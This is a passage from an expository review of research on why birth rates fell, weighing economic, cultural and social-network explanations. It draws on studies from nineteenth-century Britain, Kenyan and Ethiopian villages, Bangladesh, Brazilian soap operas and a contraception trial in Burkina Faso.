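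The effect was also much larger in French-speaking regions (0.64 standard deviations) than in regions whose languages were furthest from French (0.10). The family sizes of migrants who became French citizens reflected both the place they had moved to and the place they had left. This suggests that some of them changed their plans as adults, although people who already wanted fewer children may have preferred to settle among people who felt the same.

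### The trial of 1877

In England and Wales the birth rate suddenly began to fall in 1877, in every region and in both town and country. A slow rise in the value of schooling or the gradual spread of low fertility from France would not easily produce such a sharp break. Beach and Hanlon (2021), in *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*, propose that the decline was triggered by the trial that year of Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant for publishing a book on contraception.

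That year, the secularist campaigners Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant republished *The Fruits of Philosophy*, an old book on birth control by an American doctor, and told the police where and when they would sell it because they wanted to be arrested. The jury found that the book would corrupt public morals, and the court sentenced each of them to six months in prison, but a higher court overturned the verdict on a technicality in 1878. Newspapers that had avoided the subject now covered it at length, arguing about whether married couples had a moral right to choose the size of their families. They did not describe contraceptive methods, but pamphlets did, and by one historian's estimate people in England bought at least a million such pamphlets between 1876 and 1891.

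Beach and Hanlon first looked at people of British origin who lived outside Britain. In Canada, births in a county of entirely British origin fell by 12–13% after 1877 relative to a county of entirely French origin, with no significant divergence before then. If the cause had been something in Britain's economy, British families in Canada should have behaved like their Canadian neighbours.

In census records for individual women, British-origin women had about 5 fewer births per 1,000 women a year after 1877, relative to other women in the same county. Controlling for the household's occupation barely changes this fall of around 4%. The estimate is smaller than the one for counties partly because the individual records leave out children who lived apart from their mothers. Comparing women within a county would also miss any effect that British families had on their French neighbours.

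In the United States, Beach and Hanlon compared married women whose parents were both British-born with those whose parents came from elsewhere in Europe. After 1877, the British group had 2.5 to 3.1 fewer births per 1,000 women a year relative to the others. In South Africa's Cape Colony, births fell more in places where a larger share of the white population was British. This evidence is the weakest, because the censuses were 16 years apart and the result depends somewhat on how much weight the larger places get.

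These comparisons are difficult to explain by economics alone, because families in the same Canadian county had access to broadly the same jobs and lived under the same laws. A pure drive account has the same difficulty, since French Canadians presumably had the same sexual desires as their neighbours and could also have used withdrawal. But the comparisons show only that something passed between culturally British populations at about that time, not that it was the trial.

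To test the effect of the trial itself, Beach and Hanlon compared English and Welsh districts that gained a newspaper in 1875–1877, in time to report the trial, with districts that gained one in 1878–1880. Whether a newspaper opened just before or after the trial was probably close to chance, and the two groups of districts looked similar on most measures. The main exception was that the early group already had more newspapers, which Beach and Hanlon controlled for.

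In the five years after the trial, births per 1,000 women of childbearing age fell by 2.7 more in districts where a newspaper had opened in time to cover it. Replacing 1877 in the analysis with other years from 1872 to 1882 gave no comparable effect, except for years close to the trial, so newspapers in general did not lower births. Each early opening was also associated with about ten more surviving digitised articles on the trial. Delayed marriage explains at most 30–40% of the effect, so most of the change came from couples already married.

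The fall of 2.7 births, about 2% of the birth rate at the time, measures only the effect of having one more local paper. Almost everyone in the country could hear about the trial some other way, so its total effect could be much larger. Beach and Hanlon think the trial could account for the whole break of 1877, which is plausible but requires extrapolating well beyond what the newspaper comparison measures. They also suspect that the trial had such an effect only because the economic reasons for smaller families were already strong. This matches the case in Spolaore and Wacziarg's model where the stigma falls after the benefit of children has declined.

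### Why Quebec did not follow France

Quebec's people spoke French, but they had no early decline in fertility like the one in France. Until 1876 Quebec's birth rate was similar to those of mainly British Ontario and Nova Scotia, and after that it stayed high while theirs fell. This is evidence against the idea that low fertility simply spread with the French language.

Beach and Hanlon suggest two reasons. France lost Quebec before the Revolution, so French Canadians may have kept habits formed under the old monarchy. The Catholic Church also remained powerful there after its influence had weakened in France. A lack of contact with France could be a third reason, since few French people emigrated.

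Newspaper coverage offers some support for a cultural barrier. Beach and Hanlon found no reports of the 1877 trial in Quebec's French-language press. The same press covered Bradlaugh in the 1880s, when he refused to take a religious oath in Parliament, so its editors could follow British news. The editors or their readers seem not to have wanted coverage of the trial.

These explanations are reasonable, but researchers proposed them after they knew the outcome. If shared culture explains why Wallonia followed France, and a different part of culture explains why Quebec did not, cultural explanations could fit almost any pattern. A fairer test would measure contact and church influence first and then predict which places would follow. The migration study comes closer to this test because it measures contact directly.

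### What the Princeton data could have missed

The Princeton researchers' geographic findings have held up better than their claim that economic conditions mattered little. Brown and Guinnane (2003), in *Two Statistical Problems in the Princeton Project on the European Fertility Transition*, argue that the project's methods made economic effects hard to detect.

One problem was that the regions were large, with the average Prussian province in the data having more than 900,000 people. The Bavarian province of Oberbayern contained both the city of Munich and some of the most agricultural land in Germany. Provincial averages hide most of the difference between town and country, but not the difference between Catholic and Protestant areas, because provinces tended to have one religion. In Bavaria, differences between provinces account for 67% of the variation in religion between districts but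 less than 1% of the variation in urbanisation.

Brown and Guinnane ran the same regression on small districts and on whole provinces. Using provinces instead of districts made the estimated effect of urbanisation almost four times as uncertain in Prussia and more than 40 times as uncertain in Bavaria. With that much uncertainty, a researcher could easily find no significant effect even if the true effect was large.

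The other problem was how the project studied change. Some of its analyses compared regions at a single date, which mixes up the decline with older differences, such as how long mothers breastfed. Others asked whether places that were already urban later had larger falls in fertility. But if couples were adapting to new circumstances, births should fall as a place becomes more urban. Brown and Guinnane prefer a model of the form

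Y_it = η_i + β·X_it + ε_it

where Y_it is fertility in district i at time t, X_it is a condition such as urbanisation, and ε_it is the error. The term η_i absorbs everything about a district that stays constant, so β depends only on changes within districts. Studies of Prussia and Bavaria that used smaller districts and more suitable models of change found a clear role for economic and social forces. Brown and Guinnane are careful to add that they have shown the problem only for Germany.

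The transition dates are also open to question. Guinnane, Okun and Trussell show in *What Do We Know About the Timing of Fertility Transitions in Europe?* that the Princeton index may miss the start of a decline. If a tenth of couples halve their births and nobody else changes, the index falls by only 5%, too little for the region to count as having begun its transition. A small group of early adopters, perhaps with their own economic reasons, could go undetected for years.

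These criticisms partly apply to Spolaore and Wacziarg, who use the project's regions and dates. Language, like religion, probably varied more between provinces than within them. If so, using large regions would preserve the effect of language but blur the effects of towns and schools, so the comparison may somewhat understate economic influences. The criticisms matter much less for Lesthaeghe's villages or the Canadian women, because the units are small.

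Even with the large regions, Spolaore and Wacziarg found that economic conditions predicted the level of fertility. The table shows their estimates for 1871–1900, when the decline was spreading fastest.

| A rise of one standard deviation in | Change in marital fertility, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Linguistic distance from French | 0.36 to 0.63 higher, depending on the controls |
| Urbanisation | 0.13 lower |
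| Literacy | 0.12 lower |
| Infant mortality | 0.11 higher |
| Population density | 0.11 lower |
| Distance to coalfields | 0.08 higher |

They also cite a study of nineteenth-century France in which a simple rational-choice model explained 38% of the variation in fertility across counties and over time. That is a lot for a model without norms, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

I think the historical evidence favours a combined explanation, in which costs affected how many children couples had reason to want, and contact with people who already limited births affected when couples acted on those reasons.

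### The recent fall in rich countries

Fertility has fallen to record lows across high-income countries, and modern contraception was available before much of the recent decline. In *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, Kearney and Levine (2026) examine six countries in North America, Europe and East Asia. Each has a total fertility rate that is below replacement and at least 40% lower than in 1955.

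The total fertility rate can mislead when women postpone births, because it falls during the delay even if they eventually have the same number of children. Kearney and Levine therefore also count how many children women born in the same years have had by each age. In the United States, recent cohorts are falling further behind earlier ones. They could still catch up, but the gaps are large and conceiving becomes harder with age.

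The arrival of the pill cannot explain differences between these American cohorts. The oldest women in the comparison were born in 1968, so all of them reached adulthood after the pill went on sale. Better contraceptives may have prevented more unplanned births since then, but they would not explain why women planned fewer births.

Money seems to explain only part of the decline. Kearney and Levine cite a review of about two dozen studies in which payments worth 10% of a household's budget raised births by 0.5% to 4.1%. For the United States, they calculate that $8,500 per household might raise the total fertility rate from 1.62 to at most 1.69. In studies of California, Norway, Sweden and Austria, longer paid leave had no effect on how many children women had in total.

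Housing looks more promising. In Brazil, people who won access to housing credit in a lottery in their twenties ended up with more children than people who won it in their thirties. This fits Kearney and Levine's point that a change in prices halfway through a woman's childbearing years may come too late, because she has already made choices about work and where to live. The weak effect of baby bonuses is therefore not strong evidence against the cost account, because bonuses are small and temporary, whereas the costs that matter may be the ones people expect when they plan their lives.

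Kearney and Levine's own explanation is "shifting priorities". They argue that careers, travel, leisure and friendships now compete with parenthood more than they used to, and that choosing them has become more acceptable. They reached the same view in an earlier paper, *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, after finding that short-term changes in income and prices could not explain such a widespread decline. They cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 71% of American adults said that an enjoyable career was very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, while only 26% said the same about having children.

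A single survey cannot show that priorities have changed. Its answers may also partly reflect costs, if people who doubt they can afford children come to see them as less important. Kearney and Levine also count lost free time and career prospects among the costs of having a child, so their explanation overlaps with a broad version of the economic explanation.

Their evidence on social influence is more distinctive. They cite a study in which workers had fewer children when their co-workers did, and studies of television that also suggest social influence. In comments on another paper, Kearney (2025) describes a mix of forces pushing societies towards a "low fertility social equilibrium", to which intensive parenting and comparison between parents may contribute. If having children is easier when one's friends have them, each person who decides against it makes it slightly less attractive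 for their friends. Low fertility could then persist after its original causes had gone.

Births can fall even when people want children as much as before. Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, attributes the declines between the 1970s and the early 2000s to women's greater autonomy and a mismatch between what men and women want. Men gain more from keeping traditional roles, and women gain more from leaving them. When women with careers doubt that men will change, some have no children and others wait, often too long. On this account, some women would have had more children if they had expected more help from the father.

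## Studies of villages, migrants, twins and religious communities

To find out who influences whom, researchers have asked villagers about their friends, relatives and neighbours. They usually find that women who use contraception have friends who use it too. Friends may copy one another, but people who already want small families may also choose each other as friends. Or friends may respond separately to the same conditions, such as a new clinic or higher school fees.

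Sorting, in which people choose friends who are already like them, can look a lot like copying. Suppose half the women in a village want small families, and 40% of them use contraception, compared with 10% of the others. If women only make friends with women who share their preference, and nobody influences anybody else, a contraceptive user's friend has a 34% chance of using contraception, while a non-user's friend has a 22% chance. The odds are 83% higher for the user's friend.

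Shared conditions are just as hard to rule out. *They Destroy the Reproductive System* describes a belief, which seems to spread through gossip in rural Kenya, that modern contraceptives cause infertility. Other researchers have recorded much the same belief in Madagascar and in West Africa, thousands of miles away. Village gossip can't easily explain the similarity. Women in different places may have noticed the same side effects and drawn the same conclusion.

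### Kenyan women who went looking for advice

In *Social Networks and Changes in Contraceptive Use Over Time*, Behrman, Kohler and Watkins (2002) tried to deal with sorting by following the same people over time. They surveyed couples in four rural areas of South Nyanza, Kenya, three times between 1994 and 2000, and 497 women gave full answers in every round. Each woman said whom she had chatted with about family planning and, for up to four of these people, whether they used it.

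In interviews with 40 other women, family planning had simply come up in 56% of the conversations they described. In 36%, the woman had deliberately approached someone, often because that person had experience with contraception. One woman saw another taking a pill at a funeral and asked her about it. In such cases an interest in contraception leads to the contact, whereas a researcher looking for influence would assume that the contact led to the interest.

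The main analysis compares each woman with herself in other rounds:

log-odds of use = a × (knows at least one user) + b × (number of further users) + controls + f

The term f, like the district term in Brown and Guinnane's model, absorbs whatever stays constant, such as a woman's lasting preference for few children or for friends who can keep a secret. Knowing at least one user multiplied the odds that a woman used contraception by about 2.05, which would raise a 12% chance to about 22%. Each further user raised the odds by only 17%, which was not statistically significant. When the team ignored how women chose their contacts, as earlier studies had done, this estimate was 63%.

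This is fairly good evidence that contacts matter, but the method removes only constant differences between women. A woman who decides after her fifth child that she wants no more may then seek out users, and her change of mind would look like their influence. Behrman and colleagues checked for reverse causation and found that a woman's past use did not predict her later contacts once they removed constant differences. That check would miss women who looked for advice shortly before they started. The estimate also depends on the 156 women whose use changed and on their reports of other people's use, which they tended to overstate.

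The pattern suggests that women were responding more to information than to pressure. One user can show that the pill is not deadly, and a fourth adds little information. If women were following the majority, each extra user should have mattered about equally, and non-users should have made women less likely to take the pill. Non-users had no significant effect, but the estimate was imprecise, so some pressure remains possible.

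Social pressure may also depend on the place. Kohler, Behrman and Watkins (1999), in *The structure of social networks and fertility decisions*, looked at how closely knit women's networks were in the same district. They concluded that learning mattered most where market activity was high, and social pressure where it was low. The reasoning, set out in *Lessons from Empirical Network Analyses on Matters of Life and Death* (Behrman, Kohler and Watkins, 2008), is that loose ties bring in new information, while people who all know each other are better able to enforce conventions.

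### Best friends in Ethiopia

In *Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception in Rural Ethiopia*, Alvergne, Gibson and colleagues (2011) interviewed nearly all the married women of childbearing age in four farming villages. Each woman named up to five women she talked to most and counted among her best friends, and husbands named their own friends. Asking about friends was more neutral than asking women whom they talk to about contraception, which would pick out the people they consult. The team also knew when each woman had first used modern contraception, so they could test whether she was more likely to start after her friends had.

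They compared statistical models using a score that improves with fit and worsens with extra variables. If a model scores Δ points worse than the best one, its weight is proportional to exp(−Δ/2), and the weights sum to 1. The best model, with a weight of 0.29, used only women's personal circumstances, religion, village and radio listening. Adding the distance to the nearest user gave a model with a weight of 0.25, so the two models had nearly equal support. Adding the share of friends who were users gave a weight of 0.04.

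Personal circumstances mattered much more. Each living child raised the odds of starting contraception by 43%, and women who had been to school had about twice the odds of those who had not. Women had 3.7 children on average when they started. Friends did seem to matter somewhat for women who already had many children, which fits the idea that people use information when they have a reason to want it.

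Of the 176 women who had ever used contraception, 86% had no users among their friends when they began, so they can't have been copying a best friend unless the survey missed one. The figure is weaker evidence of whether women would copy friends if they had friends who used contraception. When 5% of women in a village use it, a woman with 2.7 randomly chosen friends, the average here, has an 87% chance of having no user among them. Use was below 1% before 1998 and reached only 18.8% in 2008, so most women had few opportunities to copy anyone.

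Alvergne and colleagues also found no signs of prestige bias. Popular women were no more likely to start using contraception, and friends who were popular, educated or wealthy had no special influence. The villages had no jobs outside farming, so having fewer children was unlikely to bring anyone status. *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, a review published ten years later, notes that direct causal evidence that prestige bias spreads small families was still missing.

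### Friends, sisters and neighbours in Poland

Rural Poland was much further into its fertility transition. Colleran and Mace (2015), in *Social network- and community-level influences on contraceptive use*, analysed interviews with 1,972 women in 22 communities where many households still grew some of their own food. Almost all were practising Catholics. About 63% had used contraception, most often the calendar method, and 28% had used what Colleran and Mace call an artificial method.

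A woman's odds of having used any method were 88% higher if a sister had used one, and 48% higher if another female relative, other than her mother, had. Her mother's use made no clear difference. This fits the idea that a mother's advice counts for less when the economy is changing quickly, as it was here.

The odds were also 72% higher for a woman with one user among her close contacts than for a woman with none, and about three times as high with two. For contraception in general, the estimated odds are lower with three or four users than with two, then jump to 15 times as high with five, with a margin of error from under three to 85. Colleran and Mace describe the pattern as broadly linear, which would suggest that women follow the behaviour of those around them more as it becomes more common, but this overstates how regular the estimates for contraception in general are.

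The wider community also mattered, but in different ways for different methods. The table shows how the odds of use changed when each characteristic rose by one standard deviation.

| Characteristic | Any method | Artificial methods |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's own education | 36% higher | No clear effect |
| Average education in the community | 36% higher | No clear effect |
| Woman's own religiosity | 12% lower | 37% lower |
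| Average religiosity in the community | No clear effect | 19% lower |

Educated neighbours therefore seem to speed up contraceptive use overall, while religious neighbours discourage only artificial methods. This fits the position of the local Church, which opposes artificial methods but teaches natural family planning in its compulsory courses before marriage. A woman who is not very religious may still avoid the pill because of her religious neighbours and limit her family by counting days.

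Women over 45 who had used any contraceptive method had an average of 3.62 children, compared with 4.00 for those who had never used one. Colleran and Mace conclude that natural methods brought about most of the decline. Users of artificial methods had 0.33 fewer children than non-users, a similar gap, but there were only 74 of them in this age group and the difference was not significant. The data show that natural methods helped to reduce births, but include too few users of artificial methods to show that those did not.

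When Colleran and Mace compared classes of explanation for contraceptive use, controlling for age, marriage and number of children, the behaviour of relatives and friends received 100% of the model weight, and women's own education and wealth received none. What a woman's friends did was therefore the best predictor of what she did, but this would also be true if like-minded women became friends. The survey recorded lifetime use at a single date, so the data don't show who started first. Controlling for friends' education did not change the results, but women can also choose friends who share their views on family size. Colleran and Mace acknowledge that they can't separate clustering from contagion.

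### Whether a null result can mean conformity

Colleran and Mace suggest that where contraception fails to spread through networks, people may be conforming to the old high-fertility norm. This is possible, but a study of friends might not detect it, because such studies compare women whose friends differ. In a village where nearly every woman's friends have large families and disapprove of contraception, there would be little difference to compare, even if those friends were keeping women from using it.

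But a failure to find influence is not evidence of conformity, since women might also avoid contraception because they want more children, fear the side effects or live too far from a clinic. If researchers count a strong network effect as cultural transmission and the absence of one as conformity, no result could count against the cultural explanation.

If women conform, those with more non-users around them should be slower to start. The studies in Ethiopia and Kenya tested this prediction, and neither found a clear effect. The Ethiopian result is therefore better read as weak evidence against conformity among friends.

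The evidence for conformity within a larger group is stronger. In the Ethiopian villages, the odds of starting contraception were 78% lower for Orthodox Christians than for Muslims, after controls for schooling, wealth and number of children. Almost everyone had heard of contraception by 2008, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the difference. The comparison is limited because the Orthodox made up less than a tenth of the population and lived alongside Muslims in only one village. Still, a norm could act through clergy, family or fear of gossip, which a count of best friends would not detect.

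### Hindus and Muslims in the same villages

Religious groups that live side by side but seldom mix can help researchers separate social influence from shared conditions. Munshi and Myaux (2006), in *Social norms and the fertility transition*, studied 70 villages in Matlab, Bangladesh, where health workers brought free contraceptives to every home every two weeks. About 18% of the people were Hindu and most of the rest were Muslim. Young married women rarely left the family compound except to visit relatives, and the two religions did not intermarry, so women almost never discussed contraception with women of the other faith.

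Contraceptive use rose slowly, from 40% of eligible women in 1983 to 63% in 1993. Munshi and Myaux estimated whether a woman used contraception from her own use six months earlier, her age, and the earlier level of use in each religious group in her village:

use now = c × (own earlier use) + β₁ × (earlier use in own group) + β₂ × (earlier use in other group) + controls

For Muslims, β₁ was 0.217 and β₂ was 0.008. For Hindus, they were 0.161 and 0.009. So if contraceptive use among a Muslim woman's Muslim neighbours rose by ten percentage points, her chance of using contraception six months later rose by about two points. The same rise among her Hindu neighbours made almost no difference.

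This is stronger evidence than a correlation between friends. A better health worker or a new road would have affected both groups in a village, so each group's use would have helped predict the other's. When Munshi and Myaux divided villages by age or education instead, they did find influence between the groups. The effect within each religion remained when they left out fishermen, who were mostly Hindu, and when they looked only at women whose health worker belonged to the other religion. The effect shrank by about a third when they allowed for differences between women that stayed the same over time.

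An explanation without social influence would require something that changed in one religious group at a time, village by village. One possibility is that a local religious leader dropped his objections. That would still be a change in a norm, but it would come from the leader instead of spreading from woman to woman.

Munshi and Myaux also assume that women's preferences don't change. In their model, some women would already like to use contraception but risk ridicule or ostracism if too few others do. As they meet other women, they learn how many are willing to use it. Two villages with the same free supplies can then end up with very different levels of use. The data fit this model, but they would also fit one in which women came to want fewer children because their neighbours did.

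Ishak and Gradstein (2022), in *Losing my Religion (or Maybe not)*, compare Christians and Muslims from the same African ethnic groups and find that Muslims have larger families on average. In the Ethiopian villages, however, Orthodox Christians had higher fertility. Religious differences therefore don't follow simply from doctrine, and the expectations of the people around someone may matter more than the religion they belong to.

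### When something outside changes other people's births

Researchers can also get around the problem by finding events that change how many children a person's contacts have without directly changing that person's own plans. *Low Fertility Around the World* (Nakakuni, Tertilt and Yum, 2026) reviews several attempts. In the Netherlands, researchers used births among the colleagues of people's siblings. People are unlikely to know their siblings' colleagues, so those births should affect them mainly through the sibling. A sibling's new baby raised a person's odds of having a child two to three years later by about 8%.

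In Italy, a 2015 reform weakened job protection for some workers, who then had fewer babies. A fall of one percentage point in the share of co-workers who had a baby reduced a person's own chance of having one the following year by about 10%. Imitation may explain this, but so may competition for promotion, or colleagues' absence making it easier or harder to take leave. In Danish data, colleagues' births reduced a person's chance of having a baby.

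The largest estimates come from China. In the 1970s, before the one-child policy, a campaign urged couples to marry later and have fewer children, and it reached different places at different times. One study estimates that when a woman's local peers had one fewer child, she had 0.63 fewer. But the campaign also put pressure on the woman directly, so the estimate depends on how well the study separated that pressure from her peers' influence.

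### The case for economic models

Mary Shenk and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models* (2013). They also worked in Matlab, and interviewed 799 women who had been married for at least five years, according to *Study on human fertility models find those based on economics* (2013). They compared three types of explanation: the risk of children dying, the costs of children and the returns to investing in them, and cultural transmission, including ideas about the value of children and the ideal family size.

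Economic models best explained both the number of births and the number of surviving children. Women who moved to cities and earned more had fewer children. These results are evidence against the view that costs had only a minor influence on fertility.

This result does not directly contradict Munshi and Myaux's. Shenk and colleagues studied which women had fewer children, while Munshi and Myaux studied when women started using contraception. Both results could be right if costs and contact play the separate roles they seem to have played in Europe. The Polish comparison, in which social factors mattered more, was also about contraception, not the number of births.

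Such comparisons depend on how researchers sort and measure their variables. Schooling is the hardest to classify, because researchers usually count it as economic, but *Evolutionary demography of age at last birth* points out that its effect may itself reflect social learning. Income is also easier to measure than a lifetime of conversations, and a badly measured influence will look weaker than it is. Shenk told Medical Xpress (2013) that the explanations were interwoven, and her team's abstract mentions important synergies between them. The study shows that economic circumstances were the better predictor in Matlab, but it does not show that culture had little effect there.

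### Daughters of immigrants

Studies of migrants separate culture from surroundings by comparing people who live in the same country but whose parents came from different countries. Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli looked at American women aged 30 to 40 in the 1970 census whose parents were born abroad. According to Nakakuni and colleagues, these women had about 0.2 more children for each extra child in the 1950 total fertility rate of their father's country of birth.

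These women had grown up with American schools, wages and contraceptives, yet the birth rate in their father's homeland still affected how many children they had. This suggests that current prices and technology were not all that mattered. The effect was fairly small, though. If women in one country had six children and women in another had three, the American daughters would differ by only 0.6 of a child. Most of the gap had disappeared within a generation, which is strong evidence that people adjust to where they live.

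Some of what remains could reflect income, discrimination or living among other immigrants. It could also reflect genes, which parents pass on along with beliefs. A German study helps separate the two by comparing migrants from the same country whose home fertility rate differed over time, since a country's genes hardly change in a few decades. It estimated that migrants had 0.15 more children for each extra child in the home rate, about half the estimate from the same data when migrants from different countries were also compared. So part of the inherited difference probably reflects lasting features of the countries, but much of it follows recent changes in their birth rates.

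Culture seems to affect some decisions more than others. Among daughters of immigrants in France, a rise of one standard deviation in the fertility rate of their parents' home country went with a 22% higher rate of third births, compared with 12% in the United States. The home country's fertility rate did not predict when women had their first child in either country.

Children may also learn from their parents' lives without copying them. A study in Norway used the fact that parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. Because a child's sex is close to random, this separates the effect of a larger family from the parents' genes and values. An extra sibling led men to have 0.26 more children and women 0.23 fewer. The researchers suggest that the women had fewer because, as girls, they saw how little time their mothers had.

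A Chinese study found the opposite for women. Where the one-child policy reduced a mother's number of children by one, her daughter had 0.67 fewer children. Genes cannot explain this, because the policy caused the mothers to have fewer children. But the daughters were born in the 1970s and spent most of their own childbearing years under the same policy, so lasting local differences in enforcement might explain part of the link.

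### What twins can and cannot show

Twin studies estimate how much of the variation in family size goes with genetic differences. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins share their upbringing to the same degree, heritability is

h² = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

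With correlations of 0.40 and 0.25, genetic differences would account for 30% of the variation in family size (a heritability of 0.30), and shared upbringing for another 10%.

In *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?* (1999), Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen used Denmark's unusually good twin records to study twins born between 1870 and 1910 and between 1953 and 1964. They found that genes influenced fertility, but the strength of this influence differed between men and women and between generations who grew up under different social conditions. A later study of Danish twins born in the 1950s found a moderate genetic influence on the number of children people had and a stronger one on the age at which they first tried to have a child.

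Heritability can change between generations even if their genes do not. Suppose that in a traditional society, genetic differences in temperament and ability contribute 0.25 to the variance in family size, differences between the families and communities people grow up in contribute 1, and luck contributes 0.75. The total variance is 2, so heritability is 0.25/2, or 12.5%. If people can then choose more freely, someone who loves babies can have four children and someone who prefers travelling can have none. Genetic differences might now contribute 1 and upbringing only 0.25. With luck unchanged, the total variance is still 2, but heritability has risen to 50%.

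High heritability therefore fits the idea that contraception and freer norms let people act on their differences, but it does not show that they were born with a wish for a certain number of children. For example, genes might make a girl better at schoolwork. She might then stay at school longer, meet teachers with small families and develop ambitions that leave little time for children. Her small family would count as partly genetic, although she learned every motive behind it. Conversely, an innate sex drive would have zero heritability if it were equally strong in everyone, because there would be no differences to explain.

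Imitation can also inflate the estimate of genetic influence. If identical twins are closer than fraternal twins and influence each other's decisions more, the formula counts the extra similarity as genetic. The Dutch evidence that siblings affect each other's childbearing makes this a reasonable concern. The formula also assigns whatever twins learn from different friends, teachers and partners to the environment they do not share. A study could therefore find no effect of shared upbringing even in a population where nearly everyone learned family size from their peers.

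### Large families in a low-fertility country

The Old Order Anabaptists show how much upbringing and community can keep a group's behaviour different from that of the surrounding society. The Amish descend largely from Swiss and German settlers. Many other Americans have similar ancestry but small families, so a large inborn difference in the desire for sex or children seems unlikely.

The Amish limit learning from outsiders. Children usually leave school after the eighth grade, at about 14, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1972. Most attend Amish schools, and the community restricts television and the internet. In the models of cultural transmission, a rare small-family norm does not spread easily when most children learn from their parents, a condition the Amish deliberately maintain.

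Young Amish adults choose whether to be baptised into the church, and most do. Those who prefer another kind of life can leave, so those who stay may differ from those who go, perhaps partly for genetic reasons. This sorting can help keep the group's families large. If Amish women had three daughters each, the group could lose more than half of those daughters and still grow.

The low cost of raising Amish children remains the main rival explanation, and the Hutterites help to test it. They own property in common, so the colony bears most of the cost of raising a child. They once had some of the largest families ever recorded, which fits this explanation. But their birth rate has fallen considerably since the middle of the twentieth century, even though they still own property in common, so a low cost to parents is evidently not enough to keep families large.

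## Experiments with television, persuasion and free contraception

People choose their friends, but they have much less control over when a television signal reaches their town or whether a researcher gives them a voucher. The arrival of a signal can therefore serve as a natural experiment. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lot who gets free contraceptives or which areas a campaign covers.

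### Soap operas in Brazil

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, although the government had no policy of reducing births and for a time banned advertisements for contraceptives. Over the same years, the share of households with a television rose from 8% to 81%. People of every class watched the evening soap operas, or novelas, nearly all from one network, Rede Globo. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, asked whether the novelas contributed to the decline in fertility.

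In 115 novelas that Globo broadcast in its two most popular slots between 1965 and 1999, 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had only one. This was partly because a plot about four or five families gets confusing if the families are big. Some of the writers also opposed the military government and worked criticism of traditional values into their scripts. The novelas did not discuss family planning, but viewers seem to have noticed the small families. When a researcher asked a group of women to portray television families and ordinary families with pictures, they showed the television families as small, rich and happy, and the ordinary ones as poor and unhappy, with more children.

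Globo's signal spread gradually. Of the 3,659 areas in the data, it reached four in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Richer areas tended to get it earlier, but governments handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, with no obvious regard for local birth rates. La Ferrara and colleagues compared each area with itself before and after the signal arrived:

chance of a birth this year = β × (Globo reaches the area) + personal circumstances + area term + year term

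The area term again absorbs lasting differences between areas, and the year term absorbs the national decline. *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (Conversable Economist, 2012) quotes the published estimate of β, a fall of 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average chance of a birth. An extra 1.6 years of schooling for the woman had about the same effect. For a woman who lived with the signal from age 15 to 49, this would add up to about 0.18 fewer children. Globo accounts for about 7% of the overall decline in births. The estimate averages over everyone in an area, including people who never watched, so the effect on regular viewers was probably larger.

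The timing supports the view that Globo reduced births. After La Ferrara and colleagues allowed for the national trend, they found that births in an area started to fall only once Globo arrived.

Television could lower births without changing what anyone wants, because a couple who watch it every evening may have less sex. La Ferrara (2015), in *Mass Media and Social Change*, lists taking up time as one of three ways in which media can affect behaviour, along with giving information and offering role models that change preferences. If watching television were enough to lower births, SBT, a rival network to Globo, should have lowered them too. SBT relied heavily on imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas, and its arrival had no significant effect on births, even in places that Globo had not reached. However, SBT had a smaller audience, so an effect would have been harder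 to detect.

Children's names give more direct evidence that viewers copied the novelas. La Ferrara and colleagues looked at the names of schoolchildren, most of them born in 1994, in a random tenth of the areas. In 33% of the areas with Globo, at least one of the 20 most popular names belonged to a main character in that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% of the areas without it (only four of 47). However, naming a baby after a character is a much smaller decision than having fewer children.

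In the 2008 version of the paper, Globo had no significant effect on the chance of a birth among women under 25, but lowered it by 8% among women aged 25 to 34 and by 11% among those aged 35 to 44. Viewers were therefore stopping having children earlier rather than starting later. Births fell more after seasons in which a heroine rose in society, and more among women close to the heroine's age. This looks like prestige bias, but the heroines were also richer and freer than most viewers. Some women may have copied the heroines' small families, while others may have wanted lives like theirs and concluded that a fourth child would get in the way.

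### India and the United States

The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed 180 villages in rural India from 2001 to 2003, and 21 of them got cable television during that time. Women in those 21 villages became less accepting of domestic violence, had a weaker preference for sons, gained more say in their households and had fewer births. These results are similar to Brazil's, but they depend on a small number of villages over a short period. Jensen and Oster did not measure what the villagers watched, so their study provides less evidence about which programmes mattered.

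The American evidence is weaker. In 2009 MTV launched *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about teenage mothers. Kearney and Levine (2015) compared areas where MTV was already popular with areas where it was not, and estimated that the series reduced teenage births by 4.3% over the next 18 months. They also found it led to more internet searches and tweets about birth control and abortion.

The economist David Jaeger and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the effect on births disappeared once they allowed for different trends in areas with different ethnic make-up or unemployment. The same method also produced an "effect" in years before the series existed. Because the series started everywhere at once, the result depends on the assumption that births in areas with many MTV viewers would otherwise have followed the same path as elsewhere. In Brazil, the signal reached different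 areas in different years, so a coincidental trend in one area is less of a problem. The searches and tweets may still show that the series made teenagers think about contraception, but its effect on births is doubtful.

### Free contraception in Burkina Faso

If the drive account is right, making contraception easier to get should lower births even if people's wishes stay the same. *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility* (Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of this, a randomised trial among 14,545 households in rural Burkina Faso.

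The women were married, aged between 17 and 35, and lived near one of 100 public health centres. At 50 of the centres, vouchers made contraception free for three years, including implant removal and consultations about side effects. At the other 50, the vouchers gave a 10% discount, which was meant to be close to normal conditions. An implant, the most popular method, usually cost about $5 to insert and $4 to remove. This is a lot of money in a region where half the rural population lived on $250 a year or less.

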